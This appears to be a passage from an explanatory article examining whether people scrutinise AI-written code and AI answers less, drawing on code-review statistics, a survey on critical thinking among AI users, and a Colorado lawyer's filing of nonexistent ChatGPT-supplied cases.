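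One comparison provides some evidence against the idea that reviewers approved AI-written code with little scrutiny. Changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer from first human review to completion, but part of that time may have been spent waiting in a queue, so the longer time doesn't show that reviewers examined them more carefully.

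The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weak evidence that the unreviewed code was sound, because someone has to notice a problem before reverting a change, just as with giving a thumbs-down. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change. The bug that made Claude Code forgetful passed several human and automated reviews, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm its cause. If the engineers repaired it with new code, a count of reverts would not have included it.

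He and colleagues also looked for such repairs. In the week or two after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code, but the researchers could not see whether a fix touched the same files. Bug fixes per developer had also grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes, and the extra fixes could have repaired old faults or new ones. Neither measure covers service failures, faults that surface months later, or code that becomes hard to maintain.

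The effect of losing human review also depends on how good the AI reviewers that replaced it are. When Anthropic tested its review tool on the faulty Claude Code changes, Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. A company that relies on automated review needs to know how many errors its tool misses, and it can't learn this from the share of changes reviewed.

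Open-source projects show a less uniform shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for changes with signs of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. This suggests that a few prolific contributors produced most of the gap.

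The review rate for people who run fleets of AI agents fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI cannot explain the whole gap between this group and everyone else. They may have worked on projects with looser rules, or been trusted enough to skip review.

### What workers say about time

Code records don't show why reviewers acted as they did. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly for examples of that use, and collected 936, such as writing an email or summarising a document. Participants reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples, which could mean setting a clear goal or improving a prompt as well as checking an answer against another source.

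The researchers then sorted participants' written explanations of what had kept them from thinking critically. Forty-four people (14%) mentioned a lack of time. One sales worker with a daily quota used AI to save time and wrote that they "don't have much room to ponder over the result". Three other reasons were more common. Eighty-three people (26%) cited trust in and reliance on the AI, 58 (18%) had trouble inspecting its answers, and 55 (17%) considered the task trivial.

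Lack of time was therefore an obstacle, but not the most common one. The 14% does not measure how many people were rushed, because the survey did not ask everyone about time pressure, and some who were short of time may have given a different reason. The reasons also overlap. Someone with only a minute to check an unfamiliar medical term might say that they lacked the knowledge, even though they might have looked it up if they had an hour. People also may not remember, or want to admit, the times when they simply didn't think.

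Confidence in the AI had a clearer link to checking. The odds that a participant reported critical thinking were about half as high for each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, in the AI's ability to do the task. General trust in AI did not predict critical thinking once the researchers controlled for this task-specific confidence. Participants may have checked less on the tasks where the AI was reliable, so these results don't show that their confidence was misplaced.

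### Haste in documented mistakes

Individual incidents can show that someone was rushed and didn't check an AI's answer, but they rarely show which of the two caused the harm. In 2023 Zachariah Crabill, a young lawyer in Colorado, filed a motion that relied on court cases that ChatGPT had supplied. He had not read them, and some did not exist. The Washington Post reported that he was burned out and that his employers had just added another case to his workload.

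Work pressure probably contributed, but Crabill had also never drafted that kind of motion before, so he might have trusted ChatGPT's cases even with a free week. Lack of time to write the motion cannot explain why he didn't tell the judge after he discovered the problem before the hearing. The state suspended his licence.

When someone submits a wrong AI answer and blames haste, the evidence that they were rushed comes largely from them, and a heavy workload is a more sympathetic excuse than carelessness. Records of when they received the answer, what they opened to check it and when they had to submit it would be more convincing. Even then, an investigator would have to find out whether the person checked similar answers when they weren't rushed.
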